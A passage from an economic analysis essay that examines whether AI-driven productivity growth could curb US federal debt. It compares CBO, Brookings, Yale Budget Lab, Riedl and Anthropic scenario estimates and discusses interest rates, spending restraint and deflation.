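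Romina Boccia, who directs budget policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that faster productivity growth quickly raises benefits for new retirees (*An AI Tax Boom Could Curtail America’s Debt. But Not Solve It*, 2026). But new retirees are a small share of all recipients in any year, so total spending still grows more slowly than GDP.

Discretionary spending is the money that Congress approves each year for areas such as defence, transport, research and education. No permanent law ties it to inflation, but CBO has to assume something about what future Congresses will do, so it assumes this spending will grow with inflation for the first ten years.

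Dynan and colleagues adapted their method from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, published in 2025. In that report, CBO assumes that faster growth never raises discretionary spending, even after the first decade. The economists found this unconvincing because discretionary spending would then shrink indefinitely as a share of GDP. That share was 6.1 percent in 2025. By 2056 it would fall to 4.5 percent under their assumption and 4.0 percent under CBO's.

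The choice helps explain why CBO's own scenario looked better. Fox reported in *One way to ease the U.S. debt crisis?* that faster productivity growth made the debt ratio in CBO's scenario flatten instead of continuing to rise. CBO also started from a lower baseline in 2025, which projected debt of 156 percent of GDP after thirty years.

### How much of the gain would last

Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Over the past sixty years, federal revenue, non-defence discretionary spending, and spending on benefits other than Social Security and the big health programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP. Defence spending has shown no trend for thirty years. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner write in a shorter article, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, that the projected spending patterns are inconsistent with how policymakers have behaved.

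Government spending tends to rise with the economy partly because agencies, like hospitals, have to pay more to keep their staff when wages rise elsewhere. A larger economy may also need more roads and airports. And although the median American's real income is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, there is still little public support for raising taxes or cutting benefits.

If all non-interest spending kept its baseline share of GDP, the 30-point reduction from spending would disappear. Faster growth would then lower the debt by only 9 points, to 166 percent of GDP. The reduction in the 94-point variant would also shrink. If the contribution from spending doubles when AI's boost to growth doubles, it accounts for nearly 60 of those points, and without it debt would end up at about 140 percent of GDP instead of 81 percent.

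That is the worst case, and the history doesn't fully support it. Dynan and colleagues find no trend in several parts of the budget, but they exclude Social Security and the major health programmes. Retirees' pensions would fall behind wages unless Congress changed the law. Discretionary spending would lose less. After ten years of rising only with inflation, it would be about 5 percent smaller relative to GDP than in the baseline. Since this spending is about 5 percent of GDP, the reduction would save a quarter of a percentage point of GDP a year and lower debt by roughly 7 points by 2056. If Congress restored only this spending, debt would still end up about 32 points below the baseline.

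Health care is the larger uncertainty. CBO assumes that faster growth leaves Medicare spending unchanged for a decade. But in the economic model described in the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an extra 0.9 points of productivity growth a year raises health spending in 2035 from 21.0 to 21.7 percent of GDP. The real interest rate also rises by half a point, and the deficit ends up at 7.9 percent of GDP instead of 7.2.

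The government pays for about half of all health care, so the extra health spending explains about 0.35 points of the deterioration. Higher interest costs must explain most of the rest. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact result, since it assumes AI barely improves health care. But it shows that faster growth can make the deficit worse if health spending outpaces the economy.

The baseline is optimistic. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026) estimated that debt would reach 131 percent of GDP in 2036, instead of 120 percent, if the courts ended many of the tariffs and Congress extended temporary tax cuts and revived lapsed health insurance subsidies. CBO also projects that revenue will rise to 18.8 percent of GDP by 2056, according to the American Action Forum, compared with an average of 17.3 percent over the past fifty years. If Congress cut taxes enough to return revenue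 to that average, AI would have to offset a larger debt.

### Does the Brookings result need the same lag?

In the favourable case modelled by Harris and colleagues, non-interest spending almost certainly grows more slowly than GDP, though this is an inference from their published results. They expect revenue to grow roughly in proportion to GDP, so its share of GDP barely changes. Yet Pringle reports that this case produces primary surpluses. CBO projects a primary deficit of 2.1 percent of GDP in 2036. If revenue keeps its share, eliminating that deficit requires non-interest spending to fall by at least 2.1 percentage points as a share of GDP.

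The fall is probably larger. The rough reconstruction used earlier assumes that the economy is 23 percent larger than CBO projects and that non-interest spending stays the same in dollars as in CBO's baseline. That spending then drops from about 19.6 percent of GDP to 15.9 percent. Interest falls by another 1.5 points, for a total drop of about 5 points, the size of the Brookings result. Non-interest spending was last that low around 2000, when most baby boomers were still working.

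If non-interest spending instead grew as fast as the economy, the primary deficit would stay at 2.1 percent of GDP, or about $1.2 trillion. Interest would cost slightly more than in the baseline because the government would have borrowed more. The total deficit in 2036 would be about $3.3 trillion, more than the $3.1 trillion CBO projects, so the $2.2 trillion saving would disappear. The deficit would still be smaller relative to the larger economy, at 5.9 percent of GDP instead of 6.7 percent.

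Growth would still lower the debt ratio. If interest rates stayed the same, an economy 23 percent larger would have debt of about 100 percent of GDP in 2036 instead of 120 percent. Higher rates would offset part of that improvement.

Faster revenue growth or cheaper health care could make the Brookings result less dependent on the lag in spending. Revenue could rise faster than GDP for a while, as it did during the internet boom. AI could also make health care cheaper, as Harris and colleagues suggest, so that spending fell behind GDP without anyone receiving less care. But a ten-year model covers the period in which CBO's methods hold spending down most. Under those methods, discretionary spending rises only with inflation, and Medicare spending doesn't respond to growth at all. The $2.2 trillion therefore depends on Congress leaving most of it unspent, as well as on AI.

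### Would Congress spend the money?

The Daily Economy's *AI Won’t Fix America’s Looming Debt Crisis* applies public choice theory, the branch of economics that assumes politicians and voters respond to incentives. Voters enjoy tax cuts and new programmes now, while much of the cost of debt falls on later generations. A politician who uses a windfall to repay debt therefore gives up votes for a benefit few current voters will notice. A smaller deficit would also weaken the main argument against new spending.

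The article's main evidence is the 2000 presidential election, when the internet boom had produced a surplus. Al Gore proposed using some of it to pay down debt. George W. Bush preferred tax cuts, Social Security and "important projects", and won. But one very close election proves little, because Gore won the national popular vote and the article itself attributes his defeat to a confusing ballot in Florida.

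The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 are better evidence, because the budget was still in surplus when Congress passed the first of them. Linden (2026), in *The deeper argument at the heart of the federal budget debate*, finds the same pattern over 25 years. Policymakers brought revenue back to its historical average but not spending, which an ageing population and rising health costs were pushing up. He argues that this extra spending wouldn't have increased deficits if revenue had stayed at its turn-of-the-century level. Keeping it there may have been unrealistic, because a share-price boom had inflated revenue in 2000 and Congress would have had to raise taxes after the crash. But his evidence suggests that lawmakers can use up a windfall through tax cuts as easily as through new programmes.

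Lawmakers can let growth reduce the debt. The budget reached surplus in the late 1990s, when for several years Congress mostly did not spend the extra revenue as it came in. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that the debt ratio fell during good economic times for most of the second half of the twentieth century.

The 1990s also fit the economists' account, because defence and Social Security spending both fell relative to GDP. But the surplus lasted only four years, and the savings in the thirty-year scenarios depend on spending restraint throughout.

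Letting spending lag behind growth is easier than making the cuts Musk attempted at DOGE, because nobody's payment has to fall. Social Security would lag behind wages without a vote in Congress. Discretionary spending is harder to hold down because Congress has to approve it every year. Members would have to keep refusing increases while revenue was growing quickly, and the politicians Musk describes seem unlikely to do that.

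AI could also create new reasons to spend. Axios suggests that widespread job losses could compel Congress to offer more generous benefits than current law provides. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Fortune that the effect on the debt depends partly on "how much you need to spend in response". Elmendorf told The Center Square that growth in his own scenarios can improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", but he neither expects nor recommends such inaction.

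The cost of helping people who lose their jobs depends greatly on the policy. Elmendorf would start with training and job placement, and would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. In 2021 the programme had $633.6 million for 107,454 people, or about $5,900 each. At that rate, helping the 3 million people out of work at any one time in the third scenario would cost about $18 billion a year, a tiny fraction of the gain from growth. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

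In *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) uses the prospect of an AI boom to answer people who object to the cost of new spending on public health care, childcare and education. He argues that the huge investment in data centres makes sense only if productivity surges, and that even one extra percentage point of growth a year would make the country far richer than CBO projects.

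Riedl calculates in Reason (2026) that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise revenue by $834 billion in 2036. If the government spent that money on childcare, it would not reduce the deficit, though the spending might well be worthwhile.

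## How much growth would be enough

At the interest rates and primary deficits that CBO projects, nominal GDP would have to grow by about 6 percent a year to keep the debt ratio from rising. CBO expects growth of about 5 percent in 2026 and less than 4 percent in 2036. AI would therefore have to add about 1 percentage point to growth now and about 2 points later, or more if faster growth pushes up interest rates.

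### What other estimates find

Estimates of AI's effect on the budget differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about growth rates. Studies cited by the economists Haskel and Corrado put AI's contribution to labour productivity growth over the next decade at between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year.

*How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, starts near the bottom of that range. It uses the forecast in Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), where AI's contribution peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Gaudette and Moller applied CBO's rules of thumb to that forecast and found that AI would lower the debt by about $435 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP, by 2035.

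Gaudette and Moller's memo says in the main text that the annual deficit would fall by 0.3 percent of GDP in 2035, but an endnote gives 0.1 percent. The larger figure is more consistent with CBO (2024), which estimated that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower each year would add $71 billion to the annual deficit after ten years. Gaudette and Moller expect AI to make the economy 1.9 percent larger by 2035, which would require growth to be nearly 0.2 points faster each year. By CBO's estimate, that should reduce the deficit by about $135 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP.

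The Yale Budget Lab's May 2026 estimate is much more favourable. It assumes that productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year, as in the moderate case Sarin described. If everyone who loses a job to AI finds another, the deficit in 2035 would be 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and debt would be about 100 percent instead of 118 percent, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

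If many people instead leave the labour force, the debt ratio rises to 108 percent when the government pays each of them $5,500 a year, and to 112 percent when it pays about $42,000. Raising the payment by about $36,500 a person therefore adds 4 points, so the first $5,500 probably adds less than 1 point. The other 7 points or so of the rise to 108 percent come from having fewer people at work, and the government would lose that money even if it paid them nothing. These figures cast doubt on the conclusion of *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) that AI could reverse the rise in debt only if Washington gave up supporting displaced workers.

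The 2023 edition of CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* projects that debt would be 137 percent of GDP in 2053 if TFP growth were half a percentage point higher each year. The baseline projection for 2053 was 181 percent, according to CRFB's *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections*.

| Estimate | Growth assumed | Year | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudette and Moller | Up to 0.2 extra points a year | 2035 | Debt $435 billion lower |
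| Yale Budget Lab, no lasting job losses | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year | 2035 | Debt 100% of GDP instead of 118% |
| Yale Budget Lab, smaller workforce | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year | 2035 | Debt 108% to 112% of GDP instead of 118% |
| Riedl | 1 extra point a year | 2036 | Revenue $834 billion higher; deficit about $600 billion lower after side effects |
| Harris and colleagues | "Once-in-a-generation" shock, roughly 2 extra points a year | 2036 | Deficit $2.2 trillion lower, or $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion after side effects |
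| CBO, 2023 edition | 0.5 extra points of TFP growth a year | 2053 | Debt 137% of GDP instead of 181% |

The 2 points for Harris and colleagues come from the rough reconstruction used earlier.

### Why Riedl's gain is smaller than the Brookings one

Riedl, also a Brookings fellow, arrives at $834 billion, well under half of the $2.2 trillion in the Brookings paper's favourable case, mostly because she assumes a smaller boom. She adds a percentage point of growth a year, as in the technology boom of 1995 to 2005, which would make the economy about 10 percent larger than CBO projects by 2036. At 17.5 cents of revenue per extra dollar of output, that would raise about $840 billion, almost exactly her figure. The $2.2 trillion saving needs an economy about 23 percent larger, which would raise nearly $1.9 trillion in revenue.

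The two figures also measure different things. Riedl's $834 billion is revenue alone, while the Brookings figure is the change in the whole deficit, including interest the government saves by borrowing less. In Riedl's scenario, that interest would add about $160 billion in 2036, bringing the total to roughly $1 trillion. Bove says the Brookings estimate also includes savings on spending, mainly from cheaper administration in health programmes.

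Riedl's $834 billion gain looks even smaller because she compares it with a larger deficit than CBO's. She assumes that Congress extends current policies, which would bring the 2036 deficit to $4.4 trillion. The gain is about a fifth of that, but would be more than a quarter of the $3.1 trillion deficit in CBO's baseline.

She then subtracts side effects, as Harris and colleagues do. She estimates that helping displaced workers will cost $250 billion a year by 2036. She also expects AI to raise interest rates by 0.4 percentage points, the middle of a range from studies by the International Monetary Fund and Ernst & Young, which would cost another $240 billion. That interest cost is four times the one Bove reports from the Brookings paper, for a boom about half the size. After adding some savings on federal staff and improper payments, she arrives at a net gain of about $600 billion. The side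 effects cancel about half of the gross gain, so the two estimates are closer than they appear from the headline numbers.

Riedl calculates that labour productivity would have to grow by about 5.5 percent a year, instead of 1.5 percent, to balance the budget. The simple method used above supports this, since 4 extra points of growth for ten years would cut the 2036 deficit by about $4.5 trillion. Eliminating the smaller deficit that CBO projects would take a little under 3 extra points. Both results assume that interest rates don't rise and that Congress spends none of the new revenue.

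### The growth rate that holds the debt steady

Keeping the debt ratio steady takes less growth than balancing the budget. Solving the debt equation for the growth rate at which the ratio doesn't change gives

*g* = (1 + *i*) / (1 − *p* / *d*) − 1

where *d* is the debt ratio at the start of the year, and *i* and *p* are the interest rate and the primary deficit, as before. With round numbers close to today's (debt of 101 percent of GDP, interest of 3.5 percent and a primary deficit of 2.5 percent), that is

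1.035 / (1 − 2.5 / 101) − 1 ≈ 6.1 percent.

The table replaces the round numbers with those in CBO's February projections.

| Fiscal year | Debt at start (% of GDP) | Interest rate | Primary deficit (% of GDP) | Nominal growth needed | Growth CBO expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 99.4 | 3.4% | 2.6 | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| 2027 | 100.6 | 3.5% | 2.3 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 2036 | 118 | 4.0% | 2.1 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

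The growth needed hardly changes over the decade. The interest rate rises, but the fall in the primary deficit from 2.6 percent of the debt to 1.8 percent slightly more than offsets this. The gap between needed and expected growth still nearly doubles, from 1.1 points in 2026 to 2.1 points in 2036, because CBO expects growth to slow. With inflation of about 2 percent, nominal growth of 5.9 percent means real growth of nearly 4 percent, close to the figure from Patterson's numbers.

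### If interest rates rise with growth

The calculation above holds the interest rate fixed while growth rises. But Dynan and colleagues note that CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, which changes the answer a great deal.

If interest rates rise by half as much as growth, each extra point of growth in 2036 closes only about half a point of the shortfall, so the economy needs about 4 extra points instead of 2. If rates rise by as much as growth, no growth rate is high enough. The interest rate in 2036 is already 0.2 points above the growth rate, and that gap stays the same whether the economy grows by 4 percent or 14 percent. The debt ratio then rises every year unless the government runs a small primary surplus.

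Faster growth can still help by shrinking the primary deficit, but only if spending grows more slowly than GDP. The next table shows how one extra percentage point of growth every year from 2027 would change the debt ratio in 2036, which CBO projects at 120 percent.

| | Interest rates unchanged | Interest rates 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interest spending stays at CBO's dollar amounts | 100% | 110% |
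| Non-interest spending keeps its share of GDP | 110% | 120% |

If spending is frozen and interest rates don't change, one extra percentage point of growth a year is enough to keep the debt-to-GDP ratio at today's level. This is close to Yale's most favourable result. If spending keeps up with the economy and rates rise as much as growth does, the extra point has no effect on the ratio. In the two mixed cases, holding the ratio near 100 percent takes about 2 extra points a year.

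The right-hand column is somewhat too pessimistic for a ten-year period because it applies the higher rate to the whole debt at once, whereas the Treasury pays it only on new bonds. By the 2040s, though, most of the debt would carry the new rate. Riedl's assumption that interest rates rise 0.4 points for each extra point of growth would also put the result between the columns.

### Growth of 15 percent

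None of this covers the growth Musk predicts. He isn't alone in expecting growth to solve the debt problem. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that "the budget may balance without us doing anything", a remark Riedl quotes and disputes. The 2030 scenarios from Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute can be used to test this idea, though they don't include a federal budget.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
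|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Net return to capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The substantial scenario would be enough to stop the debt ratio from rising in 2030. With 2 percent inflation, nominal growth would be about 7.5 percent, above the 6 percent needed, and the return to capital would rise by only half a point. But the scenario's real growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the internet boom's peak of 4.7 percent in 1999.

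In the extreme scenario, the debt-to-GDP ratio would fall fast. CBO's projections imply debt of roughly 105 percent of GDP at the start of 2030. An economy a third larger would bring that down to about 80 percent even if the government collected no extra tax.

Even growth of 15 percent might leave a deficit under today's tax system. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, about $10.9 trillion more than without AI. Nearly all of that increase goes to owners of capital. At the 15 percent tax rate that Dynan and colleagues estimate for AI's capital income, this would raise about $1.6 trillion a year. However, nearly a third of the new capital income only pays for replacing worn-out equipment, and if owners deduct that, the revenue falls to about $1.1 trillion. Both amounts are less than the deficit CBO projects for 2030,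 which is about $2.0 trillion in the same prices.

It would also create demand for much more government spending. Unemployment would reach 11.9 percent, and workers in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) would lose nearly a third of their combined pay. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the loss would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. That is about $4 trillion a year, more than twice the extra revenue.

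Even with $4 trillion of transfers to displaced workers, the debt ratio could avoid rising. Adding the transfers to the deficit and subtracting the new revenue gives a deficit of 10 to 11 percent of GDP. With debt at 80 percent of GDP and nominal growth of about 17 percent, the government could run a deficit of nearly 12 percent without raising the ratio. On this measure, Musk is right that sufficiently fast growth would solve the problem, and the government could still support displaced workers. Jack Clark of Anthropic draws a similar lesson in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). If growth is that fast, he says, "Policymakers should get ready to spend."

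The model's weak point is the interest rate. In the extreme scenario, the return to capital rises by only 1.8 points, while growth rises by more than 13 points. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't link the two. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Korinek and colleagues write that including this link could raise the return substantially, and they plan to add it in a later version.

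The investment required in the scenario also suggests that its return on capital is too low. The paper's figures for capital's share of income and its rate of return imply a capital stock of about $117 trillion in 2030 without AI. In the extreme scenario it is 56 percent larger, so investors would have to finance about $66 trillion of additional data centres, machines and buildings in about four years. That is twice what the economy would produce in a year without AI. When Korinek and colleagues make capital harder to supply, the return rises to 10.3 percent and the gain in GDP shrinks from 32 to 21 percent.

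If Treasury rates rose by 13 percentage points along with growth, the interest bill on debt of 80 percent of GDP would eventually increase by about 10 percent of GDP. The government could then no longer afford the transfers without raising taxes or letting the debt ratio rise. Rates probably wouldn't rise that far, since the Treasury usually borrows at lower rates than businesses. But the outcome for the debt depends as much on how far rates rise as on how fast the economy grows.

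Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the work saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought it might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out highly capable robots, which are half of Musk's argument, so he could reasonably expect even faster growth than the model projects. His timing is harder to defend because he predicted double-digit growth by about mid-2027, and even in the extreme scenario almost all of AI's effect on the economy comes after 2027.

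### Growth with falling prices

Musk also told Kamath that AI would probably cause deflation. For the debt, this would undo much of the benefit of growth. If real output grows by 10 percent in a year while prices fall by 6 percent, nominal GDP grows by only

1.10 × 0.94 − 1 = 3.4 percent.

That is slower than the growth CBO expects without a boom. The Treasury still owes the same number of dollars, apart from a small share of bonds whose value moves with inflation. The table starts from CBO's 2027 figures, with debt at 100.6 percent of GDP, and assumes 10 percent real growth in every row.

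| Change in prices | Nominal growth | Debt ratio a year later |
|---|---|---|
| +2% | 12.2% | 95% |
| None | 10.0% | 97% |
| −3.7% | 5.9% | 101% (unchanged) |
| −6% | 3.4% | 103% |

If prices fell by 6 percent in a year of 10 percent real growth, the debt ratio would rise by more than 2 points. Over five such years, real output would grow by 61 percent but nominal GDP by only 18 percent. The $32 trillion owed today would then buy as much as $44 trillion does now, so bondholders would receive a large share of the gains.

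Musk answers that interest rates would go to zero. If the average rate on the debt were zero, the ratio in the last row would fall to slightly under 100 percent instead of rising to 103. But the Treasury would benefit from zero rates only as its existing bonds came due. Zero rates would also be unlikely during the boom, because companies would be competing for money to build data centres and robots.

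The primary deficit could get worse too. Tax revenue follows incomes in dollars, which would grow slowly. Social Security raises benefits when prices rise but doesn't cut them when prices fall, so existing retirees' pensions would buy more each year. But the government would pay less for some of what it buys, such as software and equipment.

Congress could deal with this by taxing a larger share of income. People whose real incomes had grown by 61 percent could pay considerably more tax and still be much better off. But that is a political decision, and Musk argues that politicians won't make such decisions.

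The Federal Reserve would also try to prevent deflation. Musk assumes output will grow faster than the money supply, but the Fed can create more money, and it aims for 2 percent inflation. If it succeeded, the first row of the table would apply and the debt ratio would fall by more than 5 points a year. Musk's case that AI can solve the debt is therefore strongest if the economy grows as fast as he forecasts without the deflation he expects.

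### What the productivity figures show

Labour productivity has grown by about 2.4 percent a year since 2022, nearly the rate in Yale's scenario. If that pace lasted for a decade without large job losses or higher interest rates, it might hold the debt near 100 percent of GDP. The dispute is about whether the pace will last and whether AI has contributed to it.

Andrew McAfee, a technology researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the boom has begun, though he admits in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that he should have written "probably here". He points to work by his colleague Erik Brynjolfsson, who has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029. Brynjolfsson has not yet claimed to have won.

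Baily, Kane and colleagues (2026) are also optimistic, but more about the future than the present. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", meaning it makes research more efficient. Most inventions stop adding to productivity growth once everyone has adopted them. An invention that speeds up research can add to growth for much longer, because it leads to further inventions.

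Korinek and colleagues estimate that faster research would raise labour productivity by less than 1 percent before 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because laboratories still have to do physical work that AI can't speed up. They think this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the ways AI could help to improve AI. Even if the gains before 2030 are small, they could be large in the 2030s, when the debt ratio is due to rise most.

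CSIS researchers are more sceptical. They calculate that slower growth in labour input accounts for the entire measured pickup in multifactor productivity, another name for TFP, leaving a slightly negative contribution from technology. They also find that growth in capital input fell, which is odd if firms are equipping their workers with expensive new technology. They acknowledge that their result could be wrong if official statistics badly undercount intangible capital, such as software and know-how. This objection carries some weight because companies spend heavily on intangibles when they adopt AI, but the undercount would have to be very large for the true figures to show a boom.

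Federal Reserve researchers also see labour productivity and TFP diverging. They think individual employees may be working faster without the workforce as a whole becoming more efficient, Fortune (2026) reported in May. They add that a long period of high growth usually becomes obvious only in hindsight. TFP is the better guide to AI's effect, so on the figures through early 2026 the sceptics have the stronger case about the recent past.

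Solving the debt would take much more growth than either side is arguing about. Brynjolfsson wins his bet if productivity growth averages just over 1.8 percent, which is 0.3 percentage points above the rate Riedl starts from. An extra 0.3 points sustained for ten years would lower the 2036 deficit by about $300 billion, roughly a tenth of the deficit CBO projects for that year.
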